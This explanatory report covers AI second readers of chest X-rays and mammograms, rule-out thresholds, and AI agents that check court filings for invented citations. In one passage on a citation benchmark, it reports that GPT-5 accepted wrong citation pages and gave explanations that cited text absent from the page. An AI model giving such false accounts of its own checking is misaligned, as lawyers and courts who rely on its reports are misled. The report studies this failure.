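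## AI second readers of chest X-rays and mammograms

Software must analyse the image as well as the report to catch a tumour that the radiologist never mentioned. Some second readers work after the radiologist has signed the report, and another person reviews their flags later. Others raise an alert while the radiologist is still reading. This timing largely determines how much trouble a false flag causes, and therefore how many a hospital can accept.

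### After the report is signed

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested a second reader on 25,104 chest X-rays from a general hospital in Tilburg and a cancer centre in Amsterdam. Oxipit's software checks each image for findings that would matter if missed, such as lung nodules. A separate program extracts the findings from the radiologist's signed report. The software flags the case if the image seems to show a finding that the report omits.

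The AI flagged 5,289 X-rays (21%). A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed them all and sent 47 to the hospitals, whose radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant misses. These were 25 nodules, six cases of air around the lung (pneumothorax) and four areas of clouded lung. One nodule, on an X-ray originally reported as normal, was a metastasis of ovarian cancer.

That is 151 flags for each confirmed miss, a positive predictive value of 0.7%, far lower than that of any of the sepsis models. But the first review took less than five hours, at about 3 seconds a flag, which works out to roughly 8 minutes for each confirmed miss. At $4.74 a minute, the rate for a radiologist's time in the three-pass proofreading study, each confirmed miss cost about $36 to find. If each flag had taken a minute, the cost would have been about $716. Neither figure includes the software or the hospitals' own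 review of the 47 cases.

The reviewer could check flags this quickly because they were reviewed in batches. The reviewer saw the cases in a list, with the suspicious area highlighted, and wrote comments only on the few that went back to the hospitals. Nobody had to stop another task. The hospitals' radiologists received only 47 flags, three-quarters of them correct, so they had little reason to start distrusting them. If all 5,289 flags had appeared as pop-ups, they would have interrupted about one report in five, and the radiologists would have had to dismiss 150 for each useful one.

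The risk of distrusting the AI's flags passes to the reviewer, who rejected 112 of every 113. Topff and colleagues say most were obviously false, which could explain the 3-second reviews, but so could boredom. Nobody re-read the 5,242 rejected cases, so they may contain real misses. Oxipit, which employs the reviewer, has an interest in passing on enough cases to make the service look useful, and the hospitals' own check guards against that. It also has an interest in quick reviews, but the study had no check on flags rejected too hastily. A hospital could add one by including X-rays with known misses in the batch without telling the reviewer.

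The study couldn't measure the software's sensitivity because nobody re-read the 19,815 unflagged X-rays. The software also isn't designed to catch a nodule that the radiologist described but wrongly called harmless. Because the X-rays were at least several months old, the test doesn't show how quickly a warning would reach the hospital. A delay of a few days may matter little for a nodule but a great deal for a pneumothorax.

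A higher threshold would remove some false flags but not those caused by vague reports. In a sample of 529 flagged reports, 94 used phrases such as "known extensive disease" instead of listing each finding. Limiting the software to one type of finding may help more. Topff and colleagues cite a study by Cavallo and colleagues in which software checked only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm on emergency CT scans. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and 34 of those flags (68%) led to an addition to the report.

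The yield also depends on what counts as a miss. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed disagreements between AI and radiologists in a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS trusts. The AI and the radiologists disagreed on 30% of the X-rays, and 4,994 (19%) of the 26,505 cases that the experts reviewed called for some action. This 19% isn't comparable with the Dutch 0.7%, because most of the 4,994 were incidental findings for the family doctor, and the disagreements included findings that the radiologist had reported and the AI had missed.

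The trial better indicates how a second reader might help patients with lung cancer. Of 558 such patients, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist had reported as normal and the AI had marked abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal. Some of those 53 cancers may not have been visible on the X-ray, since the AI could have marked it abnormal for another reason.

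Review may take longer than three seconds for other types of scan. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI and the report disagreed on 546 of 650 examinations, and a specialist agreed with the report in all but two of those cases. Many disagreements were about the size, number or location of nodules, which a reviewer can't usually settle at a glance.

### An alert during mammogram reading

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 of the programme's sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could use Vara MG, a commercial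 mammogram viewer with AI, whose maker contributed to the study.

Vara MG scores each mammogram from 0 to 1 and applies two thresholds. It tags mammograms below the lower threshold "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. Mammograms above the upper threshold can trigger an alert, called the safety net, but only after the radiologist has judged them unsuspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist then keeps or changes the decision. Waiting for the radiologist's first judgment keeps the alert from influencing it and avoids alerts about something the radiologist has already found.

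The thresholds were calibrated on earlier mammograms representative of German screening. With these thresholds, on average, 60% of mammograms were tagged normal and 1.5% exceeded the alert threshold. The 1.5% limits the number of interruptions in practice, but Eisemann and colleagues report no cost ratio as its basis.

| | Women |
|---|---|
| Screened with AI support | 260,739 |
| Above the alert threshold | 3,959 |
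| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Recalled after accepting the alert | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists saw an alert for about one woman in 117 and accepted 48% of the alerts, a much higher rate than for most drug alerts. About one alert in 11 (9%) led to a cancer diagnosis. The alerts' true positive predictive value could be higher, because some of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected may also have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check this after two to three years of follow-up. A radiologist who rejects an alert may worry about how a jury would judge the decision if the woman turns out to have cancer.

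An alert during reading takes much longer to deal with than a flag in a batch. The median reading time was 99 seconds for mammograms above the alert threshold and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. If the alert caused the whole difference, each cancer found would have taken about 13 extra minutes of reading, not counting consensus conferences and further tests. That is close to the 8 minutes per confirmed miss in the Dutch study, even though the Dutch software raised about 14 times as many flags per confirmed miss. The true figure is probably below 13 minutes, because a suspicious mammogram takes longer to read anyway.

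Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim may be too strong, because even without the alert, the other radiologist could have sent some of the women to a consensus conference.

The overall effect is harder to estimate because nobody randomized the mammograms. Radiologists chose the AI viewer or their usual one for each examination, and a mammogram counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which gave the AI group easier cases. The researchers corrected for this by weighting the results according to the AI's tag and the set of radiologists who read the mammogram.

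| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7–30.8%), with no clear difference in recalls. Before adjustment, though, the recall rate was 16% higher with AI. The easier cases in the AI group should have lowered that rate, so radiologists who recall more women anyway probably used the AI viewer more. The conclusion about recalls therefore depends on how well the weighting works. The detection result has some independent support, since the 204 cancers found through alerts amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0.

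Some of the extra detection may not be beneficial. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts that may never cause harm, accounted for about 0.6 of the additional cancers per 1,000 women. The rise in invasive cancers detected, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. However, 142 of the 204 cancers found through alerts were invasive.

Radiologists can correct some of an AI reader's mistakes, but this may not make up for a badly chosen threshold. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI replaced the first of two readers. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the threshold produced too many false positives.

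### Default thresholds and local ones

PRAIM's radiologists could ignore the alerts or use another viewer, but the thresholds came with the software. Some products let customers change the thresholds. For example, the version of the mammography system Transpara described in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* marks regions that score above 60 out of 100 by default.

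Products sold for the same purpose can perform very differently at their default thresholds. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three detectors of bleeding in the brain on 3,902 emergency CT scans at the vendors' default settings. Sensitivity was 61%, 64% and 90%. The most sensitive product, from Aidoc, also had the fewest false positives, so thresholds alone can't explain the difference. Aidoc's product caught 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, while the other two caught three each. A hospital using either of those two could lower the threshold, but that would add to an already higher number of false positives.

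When the model is good enough, a hospital can look for a better threshold with its own data. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues did this at a university hospital in Munich with a system that was not yet on the market (*Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, 2025). They measured sensitivity on 563 X-rays that six radiologists had read, a set selected to include many abnormal ones. They then ran the system on 15,786 routine X-rays and counted how many it would flag at each threshold. The second step needs no expert readings, so other hospitals could repeat it easily.

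Their rule was to keep lowering the threshold until one more percentage point of sensitivity would add more than one percentage point to the share of X-rays flagged. They calculated it separately for inpatients and outpatients, and another radiologist read 200 X-rays from each group to test the results:

| | Sensitivity, default | Sensitivity, local | Specificity, default | Specificity, local | False flags per extra finding |
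|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung, outpatients | 47% | 87% | 98% | 69% | 2.3 |
| Fluid around the lung, inpatients | 76% | 94% | 89% | 66% | 1.5 |
| Nodules, outpatients | 81% | 94% | 78% | 33% | 41 |
| Nodules, inpatients | 91% | 91% | 68% | 82% | – |

For fluid around the lung, the default threshold missed more than half of the outpatient cases, and the local threshold caught most of them, with about two false flags for each. For inpatient nodules, a higher threshold removed 26 false flags from the 200 X-rays without losing a nodule, though there were only 11 to lose. The outpatient nodule threshold looks much worse, because it caught only two more nodules and added 83 false flags.

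The one-for-one rule seems to take account of how common each finding is, but the prevalence cancels out. If lowering the threshold raises sensitivity by ΔS and the false-positive rate by ΔF, the share of X-rays flagged rises by

π × ΔS + (1 − π) × ΔF.

Setting this equal to ΔS gives ΔF = ΔS, which is the condition for the Youden index. The two methods gave different thresholds in Munich only because Rudolph and colleagues took sensitivity from one group of patients and the share flagged from another. Like the index, their rule therefore ignores how serious a missed finding is. They describe the result as an upper limit on how sensitive the system should be. Within that limit, a hospital still has to decide how many false flags it will accept for each extra finding, and the rules for cleared devices may restrict which settings it can change.

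One hospital may need several thresholds for the same finding. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine in a Swiss screening programme (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*). The AI's median score was 10 on the Siemens machine, 8 on the GE machine and 3 on the Philips machine. With a threshold of 23 for all three, sensitivity was about 90% on the Siemens and GE machines but 66% on the Philips.

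Separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips reduced the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the AI caught two more cancers overall. Sensitivity on the Philips machine rose only to 77%, so Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the AI. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which included only 35 cancers from the Philips machine, so the benefit may be smaller for new patients.

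### Recalibration after a shift in the data

A threshold that suits a hospital's old data may not suit its current patients and equipment. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), some of whom were Google researchers, evaluated Google's mammography AI in the NHS in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They set a threshold for each screening service from its past mammograms. On 115,973 mammograms from five services, mostly taken in 2015 and 2016, the AI detected more cancers than the first human reader but would have recalled more women (6.5% compared with 5.5%).

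In late 2023, the researchers began running the AI at 12 sites of two London services without letting its results affect patient care. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, while the human first readers' rates were 3.8% and 5.3%. As a second reader, the AI would have sent many more cases to arbitration, where further readers settle disagreements.

Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to several changes since 2016. The services had introduced newer scanners. In the older data, the AI had already recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the newer Hologic model, compared with 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. The human readers had become more specific, especially at one service, which widened the gap between them and the AI. The mix of patients also differed.

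The AI still ranked mammograms well, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts, as in the older data, so the researchers could raise its threshold without changing the model. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and arbitration to stay below 2.5 times its usual level. With the new thresholds, the AI recalled 6.7% of women at one service and 10% at the other, while the first readers recalled 4.7% at both. The first service just met the recall target, but the second missed it, with a rate more than five points above the first reader's.

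The study used recall rates because reliable cancer results take much longer to collect. The initial period covered 3,678 women. At the study's overall rate, only about 29 of them would have had a cancer found at screening, which is too few to measure sensitivity reliably. But a fixed recall rate has the same weakness as a fixed number of flags per shift when cancer becomes more common, as it did in the second period.

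Google's staff could also have chosen the threshold from recent cases, which would have reflected the newer scanners, instead of data from seven or eight years earlier. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion study, a developer chose the threshold from 10,000 cases at each screening centre, as the company said it would do before clinical use. The centre would still have to recheck the threshold after the next change of equipment.

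### Mammograms that nobody reads

With all of these systems, at least one radiologist still reads every image. A rule-out system instead reports the least suspicious mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them, so nobody has a chance to notice a cancer that the system missed.

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) scored 114,229 past mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco with Mirai, a freely available model that estimates breast cancer risk. They then simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms at or below a chosen score. Of the women screened, 864 were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Radiologists had recalled 716 of them at screening and missed 148.

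Bernstein and colleagues start with the cancers among the unread mammograms and subtract those that the radiologists had missed anyway, since rule-out doesn't make those women worse off. They then give credit for any extra cancers that radiologists find in the remaining mammograms because there are fewer to read and a higher share show cancer. Nobody knows how large that credit should be, so they tried several values.

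| | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms nobody reads | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of those, cancers radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Net extra misses if radiologists now find 10% of the cancers they missed in the rest | 17 | 134 |
| Net extra misses if they find 30% | −9 | 121 |

The paper's estimate that caseload could fall by 36% with no additional missed cancers assumes that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed among the remaining mammograms. To break even, they would have to find 23% (30 of 129). That seems optimistic at this cut-off, where the share of mammograms with cancer rises only from 0.76% to 1.1%. Bernstein and colleagues present the 30% as an illustration and recommend measuring the real figure in a study where radiologists read with and without rule-out.

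The cut-off of 0.20 maximises the Youden index, and Bernstein and colleagues call it mathematically optimal. At this prevalence, maximising the index means giving one cancer the same weight as about 131 unnecessary readings. PRAIM's radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each mammogram with a normal tag, so 131 readings would take less than an hour and a half. Few screening programmes would knowingly give up a chance to catch a cancer to save that much time.

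Raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.20 removes another 44,093 mammograms from the list and loses 111 more cancers that radiologists had caught, or one for every 397 mammograms. At 39 seconds per mammogram, that saves about 4.3 hours of reading per lost cancer, compared with about 15 hours at the lower cut-off. Rule-out also spares healthy women unnecessary recalls. The lower cut-off would have avoided about 81 of these per lost cancer, and the increase to 0.20 about 30. These figures don't include any extra cancers found among the remaining mammograms.

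In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023), Fan, Thompson and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, propose giving relative values to outcomes such as missed cancers and avoided recalls, then comparing the totals. Bernstein and colleagues object that such values are hard to define and defend, and that the method ignores cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway. But a rule that allows no extra missed cancers also contains a value judgment, since it implies that no number of avoided recalls could justify even one. Stating the values openly at least lets patients and doctors dispute them.

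Other developers choose the cut-off from sensitivity alone. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) describes a cut-off just low enough to keep every cancer in the test set, which would have removed 43.8% of examinations. That cut-off depends on the one woman whose cancer had the lowest score, so it may miss cancers in new patients. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* describes a system with a target sensitivity of 99%, or alternatively 97%. On the San Francisco data, a 99% target would have let Mirai rule out somewhere between 10% and 21% of mammograms, compared with 36% in the main example. A better model could rule out more, and *TRUST* (2026) describes building the rule-out criterion into a model's training.

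The same scores can also support a very different threshold. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, researchers used Mirai and the same number of past mammograms to select the top 10% of women for faster reading, a figure based on how many women the clinic could handle. A radiologist still reads the mammogram of a woman just below that threshold, so a mistake only delays her result.

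PRAIM suggests that even a normal tag may make radiologists less likely to catch a cancer. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms, or one in about 7,700. In the control group, where the viewer didn't display the tag, they found 25 among 107,164 tagged mammograms, or one in about 4,300. The cancer counts are small and the groups weren't randomized, but radiologists may have looked less carefully at mammograms when they could see that the software had called them normal. If so, the number of cancers they found in those mammograms would understate how many full rule-out would miss.

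To check a rule-out system in use at the 0.05 cut-off, radiologists would need to read about 1,370 ruled-out mammograms for each cancer they could catch. Finding ten would take about 13,700, a third of the reading the system had saved. A new scanner could make the system less safe if its images received lower scores, as those from the Philips machine did in Switzerland, because more women's mammograms would fall below the cut-off and go unread. The hospital could see the share of unread mammograms rise within days, but the missed cancers would appear only when women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening.

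## Checking court filings for invented citations

A citation in a court filing is much easier to check than a shadow on a mammogram, because anyone with access to the cited case can read it. But lawyers and people representing themselves have filed so many briefs citing cases invented by AI that software companies now sell tools to detect them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a public database listed 1,058 US cases involving such filings by the start of June 2026. About 60% came from people without a lawyer and the rest from lawyers. The count includes only filings in which somebody noticed the problem and a court wrote about it.

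### Five kinds of wrong citation

In the citation "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", the numbers point to volume 997 of a series of printed reports. The opinion starts on page 762, and the passage that supports the lawyer's claim is on page 767. Any of these parts can be wrong. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, a study from Princeton University, sort the errors found in real filings into five types:

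| Error | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", from an invented series | A database of cases |
| Mismatched name | "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338", where the numbers belong to Cinel v. Connick | A database of cases |
| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of page 514 | The opinion with its printed page numbers |
| Misquotation | "resides within those exclusions" instead of "falls within those carve-outs" | The text of the opinion |
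| Misrepresented holding | The wrong standard for reviewing a lower court's decision | The text, and legal judgment |

A database lookup can catch the first two, but only if it compares the case name with the citation numbers. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a New York trademark case, Judge Failla describes a brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC, 908 F.3d 49". Those numbers belong to a criminal appeal with different parties. A real Himmelstein case against Comcast exists, but it has other numbers and concerns credit reporting, which was unrelated to the argument. A checker that looked up only the numbers or only the name could have passed the citation.

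### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements, most of them wrong, that language models had made about real cases. The full set has 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of them (25%) contain an error. The researchers tested the checkers on 390 of the excerpts.

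Each model worked as an agent, choosing its own next step, up to a limit of 30 steps. It could search the web, search inside an opinion, or look up a citation on CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit. The researchers also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, using the Opus 4.8 model and similar tools.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
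| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| False flags per 100 errors present | 122.5 | 19.7 |

For every 100 errors, GPT-5 catches about 22 more than Claude Code and raises about 103 more false flags, or nearly five for each extra error caught. GPT-5 is therefore the better checker for anyone who would accept more than five false flags to catch one more error.

The F1 score reverses this ranking because it weights false flags and missed errors equally. Few lawyers would consider looking up a genuine case unnecessarily as bad as filing an invented one. The F2 score, which gives recall more weight, would put GPT-5 ahead by 70% to 65%.

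The extra errors are not all serious ones:

| | Share of errors in the full set | GPT-5 recall | Claude Code recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 14% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 17% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 16% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 15% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | 38% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

More than a third of GPT-5's lead comes from catching wrong page numbers, which waste a reader's time but rarely misstate the law. A lawyer who worries mainly about invented cases would see a smaller difference. The test contained only about 31 invented cases, and Claude Code missed two.

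The price of five false flags per extra error also depends on one citation in four being wrong. To see how often AI invents citations, Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents. The share of citations with a non-existent case or a mismatched name fell from about 25% for early versions to 1.2% for one in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. The next table applies the benchmark's error rates to 1,000 citations, with 6.6% standing for an unchecked AI draft and 1% for a more careful brief:

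| Citations with an error | GPT-5: caught / false flags | Claude Code: caught / false flags | Extra false flags per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 208 / 301 | 155 / 49 | 5 |
| 6.6% | 56 / 373 | 41 / 60 | 22 |
| 1% | 8 / 396 | 6 / 64 | 154 |

In the careful brief, only 2% of GPT-5's flags and 9% of Claude Code's would be right.

### Real cases missing from a free database

CourtListener doesn't have every case. It returned nothing for 2,854 of the 27,949 citations (10%) in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. Most of the unmatched citations used numbers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases.

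A simple checker might flag every citation it can't find. In an AI draft with 6.6% invented cases, 1,000 citations would include 66 invented ones and about 95 real ones missing from CourtListener, so 41% of the flags would be right. If only 1% were invented, 9% of the flags would be right. The checker's report should label flagged citations "not found" and name the database, rather than call them "invalid", because a failed search doesn't prove that a citation is invalid.

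The test set included 132 real citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 87 of them, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. GPT-5 did better than Gemini partly because it searched beyond CourtListener. In one example, it found a court document on a government website that cited the same case with the same Westlaw number. Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself, which can confirm that a case exists but doesn't check the Westlaw number.

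However, better access to case law would not remove most of the false flags. The recall figures imply that the test set contained about 314 errors, so GPT-5 raised roughly 385 false flags. Missing cases account for fewer than one in ten of these flags, unless the same cases came up repeatedly. Access matters more for wrong page numbers, because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

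### What planted errors leave out

Liu and colleagues created non-existent cases by combining random numbers with the names of report series that don't exist, so an agent can spot such a citation from the series alone. Language models often invent citations in real series, as in the Himmelstein example, and then a failed lookup could mean either an invented case or a gap in the database. The test largely avoids this problem because the researchers never altered a citation that was missing from CourtListener. Every missing case from a real series was therefore genuine, and a model could safely treat it as real. GPT-5's 100% recall for non-existent cases may not hold in practice.

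The planted misquotations may be harder to detect than real ones. The researchers replaced one or two words with synonyms, whereas an AI-written brief may contain a whole sentence that appears nowhere in the opinion.

Full briefs can also be much longer than the excerpts. The median excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000. Even on these short excerpts, GPT-5 used all 30 allowed steps 29.5% of the time, and running out of steps caused more than a third of the misses the researchers examined. A firm that runs an agent on a full brief should give it one citation at a time and confirm that it has returned a verdict on each.

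Some apparent false flags turned out to be correct. The agent found 17 small mistakes that the lawyers had made themselves, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for Plyler v. Doe, and the researchers changed the answer key to count them as errors.

### Newer models and stricter prompts

A more recent test, *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), gives models the text of the cited page, so they don't need database access. It took real citations from court opinions and briefs, then either substituted an unrelated case or changed only the page number. The models had to decide whether the text supported the lawyer's claim. All fourteen configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

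In one example, a brief quoted a court on the need to read statements in context, but the page supplied was about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its explanation attributed a sentence to the page that wasn't there. Verma found the same kind of false explanation for about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed. A lawyer who reads only the checker's explanation could easily believe it.

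Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it covered the same topic. As with AI Consult in Nairobi, the wording acted as a threshold. The last column below shows the cost of the change in court opinions if 1% of citations have a wrong page:

| | Recall, old to new prompt | False-positive rate, old to new prompt | Extra false flags per extra error caught |
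|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% to 51.5% | 4.1% to 5.1% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% to 67.7% | 11.0% to 13.7% | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% to 73.2% | 13.1% to 19.5% | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% to 77.9% | 11.9% to 36.4% | 130 |

Verma concludes that the prompt made the models flag more citations of all kinds without making them better at telling wrong ones from correct ones. That seems too harsh for Opus 4.6, which caught 15 more wrong pages in every 100 and wrongly flagged only one more correct citation in every 100. The table also shows that a vendor who replaces the model but keeps the prompt may change the threshold a lot without telling anyone.

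Ordinary text search could have caught many of the misses. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a citation that included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. A checker can search for exact quotations first, then use the language model to check the remaining claims.

Developers have since released stronger models than any in these two studies, and a checker built on one of them should do better. Buyers will still need to ask how common errors were in any test a vendor cites. In another benchmark, *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), three-quarters of the 3,396 legal claims are contradicted by the cited case or absent from it.

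### Commercial checkers

*Fighting Hallucinations*, a column by Black in the *ABA Journal*, describes seven checkers that work alone or inside drafting software. LawDroid CiteCheck AI compares citations with public databases such as CourtListener and colour-codes them as valid or invalid. BriefCatch RealityCheck looks up citations in a database and uses AI to analyse quotations and holdings. CaseRead and GroundTruth are free, and CiteSentinel starts at $19.99 per document.

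Black gives no error rates for these products and mentions no setting that would let a lawyer change the sensitivity. Most buyers therefore see only the coloured marks that the vendor's threshold produces, and cannot tell whether the product behaves more like GPT-5 or more like Claude Code. Black does advise asking vendors about accuracy and which databases they use.

A firm can make its own rough estimate of a checker's false-positive rate by running it on old briefs whose citations its staff have already verified. Every flag is then a false positive, so ten briefs with 60 citations each would give a usable estimate. Measuring recall takes more work, because someone has to plant realistic errors or collect real ones from sanctions rulings.

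### The duty to read the case

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in law. The federal appeals court in New York held in 2024 that the rule requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the cases they cite.

In the Flycatcher case, a defendant's lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of 60 cited cases didn't exist. He said he had put it through three rounds of AI review, including the legal research service vLex and the cite-checker Paxton AI, and that the software must have introduced the errors. In a February 2026 ruling, Judge Failla rejected most of this account and said he would have broken Rule 11 even if it were true, because he had cited cases without reading them.

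Other courts have ruled similarly. In an order reproduced by Spill, a judge rejected the excuse that a lawyer had checked the cases but not the quotations, and wrote that an inquiry that doesn't verify quotes is "never reasonable". In a ruling that appeared on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court said that both lawyers and people representing themselves must verify their filings. According to TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors, a California appeals court held in *Noland v. Land of the Free* that a lawyer could not escape sanctions by saying he hadn't known that AI invents cases.

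The American Bar Association (ABA) addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in 2024. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* summarises the ABA's position as a duty to understand the limits of AI and independently verify its output.

Many judges have issued their own standing orders on AI, and Browning (2025) describes orders that require lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI and certify that they have verified the result. In May 2026, however, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) barred lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure and certification rules. It also amended rule 2.515 so that anyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Another part of the rule covers only what the signer knows or believes, but the new clause has no such qualification. Under a literal reading, a single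 invented case breaks the rule even if the signer checked carefully, although the court can choose whether to impose a sanction.

CanLII, a free database, makes the duty to check citations easier to meet in Canada. It covers every Canadian jurisdiction and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. Ontario's human rights tribunal said in a 2025 decision, quoted by Liu and colleagues, that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge can't assume checking is that easy for someone without a Westlaw subscription. However, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in an earlier article, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, that CanLII doesn't allow AI agents to search it, so Canadians have to do the checking themselves.

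None of these courts or professional bodies names an acceptable error rate. Parties in document review can negotiate a recall target, but a lawyer who cites an invented case cannot defend it by showing that the checker had 95% recall. A good checker might still affect the penalty. Failla wrote that judges who impose sanctions on their own initiative must find bad faith, and she found it partly because the lawyer knew, or avoided learning, that his methods were likely to produce false citations. Bad faith would be much harder to find in a lawyer who had used a well-tested checker and then missed one case. But the court in the Volokh Conspiracy ruling asked only whether the lawyer should have known that the citations were wrong, and reading the cases would usually have shown that.

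### What follows a miss

*Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) collects recent rulings, including most of those below. *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) reports the New York penalty, and another post on The Volokh Conspiracy reports the Farris ruling.

| Case | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Noland v. Land of the Free (California, 2025) | $10,000, payable to the court |
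| New York state appeals court (2026) | $10,500 for the lawyer and the firm |
| Williams v. Honl (Oregon, 2026) | Just over $8,000 of the other side's legal fees |
| Support Community v. MPH International (federal court, California, 2025) | Legal fees, and no new authorities to replace the invented ones |
| United States v. Farris (federal appeals court, 2026) | No pay for the appointed lawyer, and a new lawyer for the client |
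| Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue (federal court, New York, 2026) | Judgment against the client |

In Flycatcher, Judge Failla imposed the loss of the whole case after the lawyer had put false citations in two more documents despite her warnings. A lawyer should not expect that sanction after one mistake. Milder sanctions can also harm clients. Farris, a criminal defendant who could not afford a lawyer, had to wait for new briefs before his appeal could proceed.

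### The lawyer before filing

Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and checking a flag takes five minutes, so a false flag costs $25. If somebody notices half of the invented cases the lawyer misses, and each one noticed leads to a $10,000 sanction, a miss costs $5,000 on average. The lawyer should then accept up to 200 false flags to catch one more invented case, so the threshold for checking a citation is about a 0.5% chance that it is invented. On these figures, GPT-5 is worth its extra false flags even if only 1% of citations are wrong.

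Lawyers must read every case they cite, which is equivalent to setting the threshold at zero and flagging every citation. Running a checker with a low threshold before that reading adds almost no work, because the lawyer will open all the cases anyway and can start with the flagged ones.

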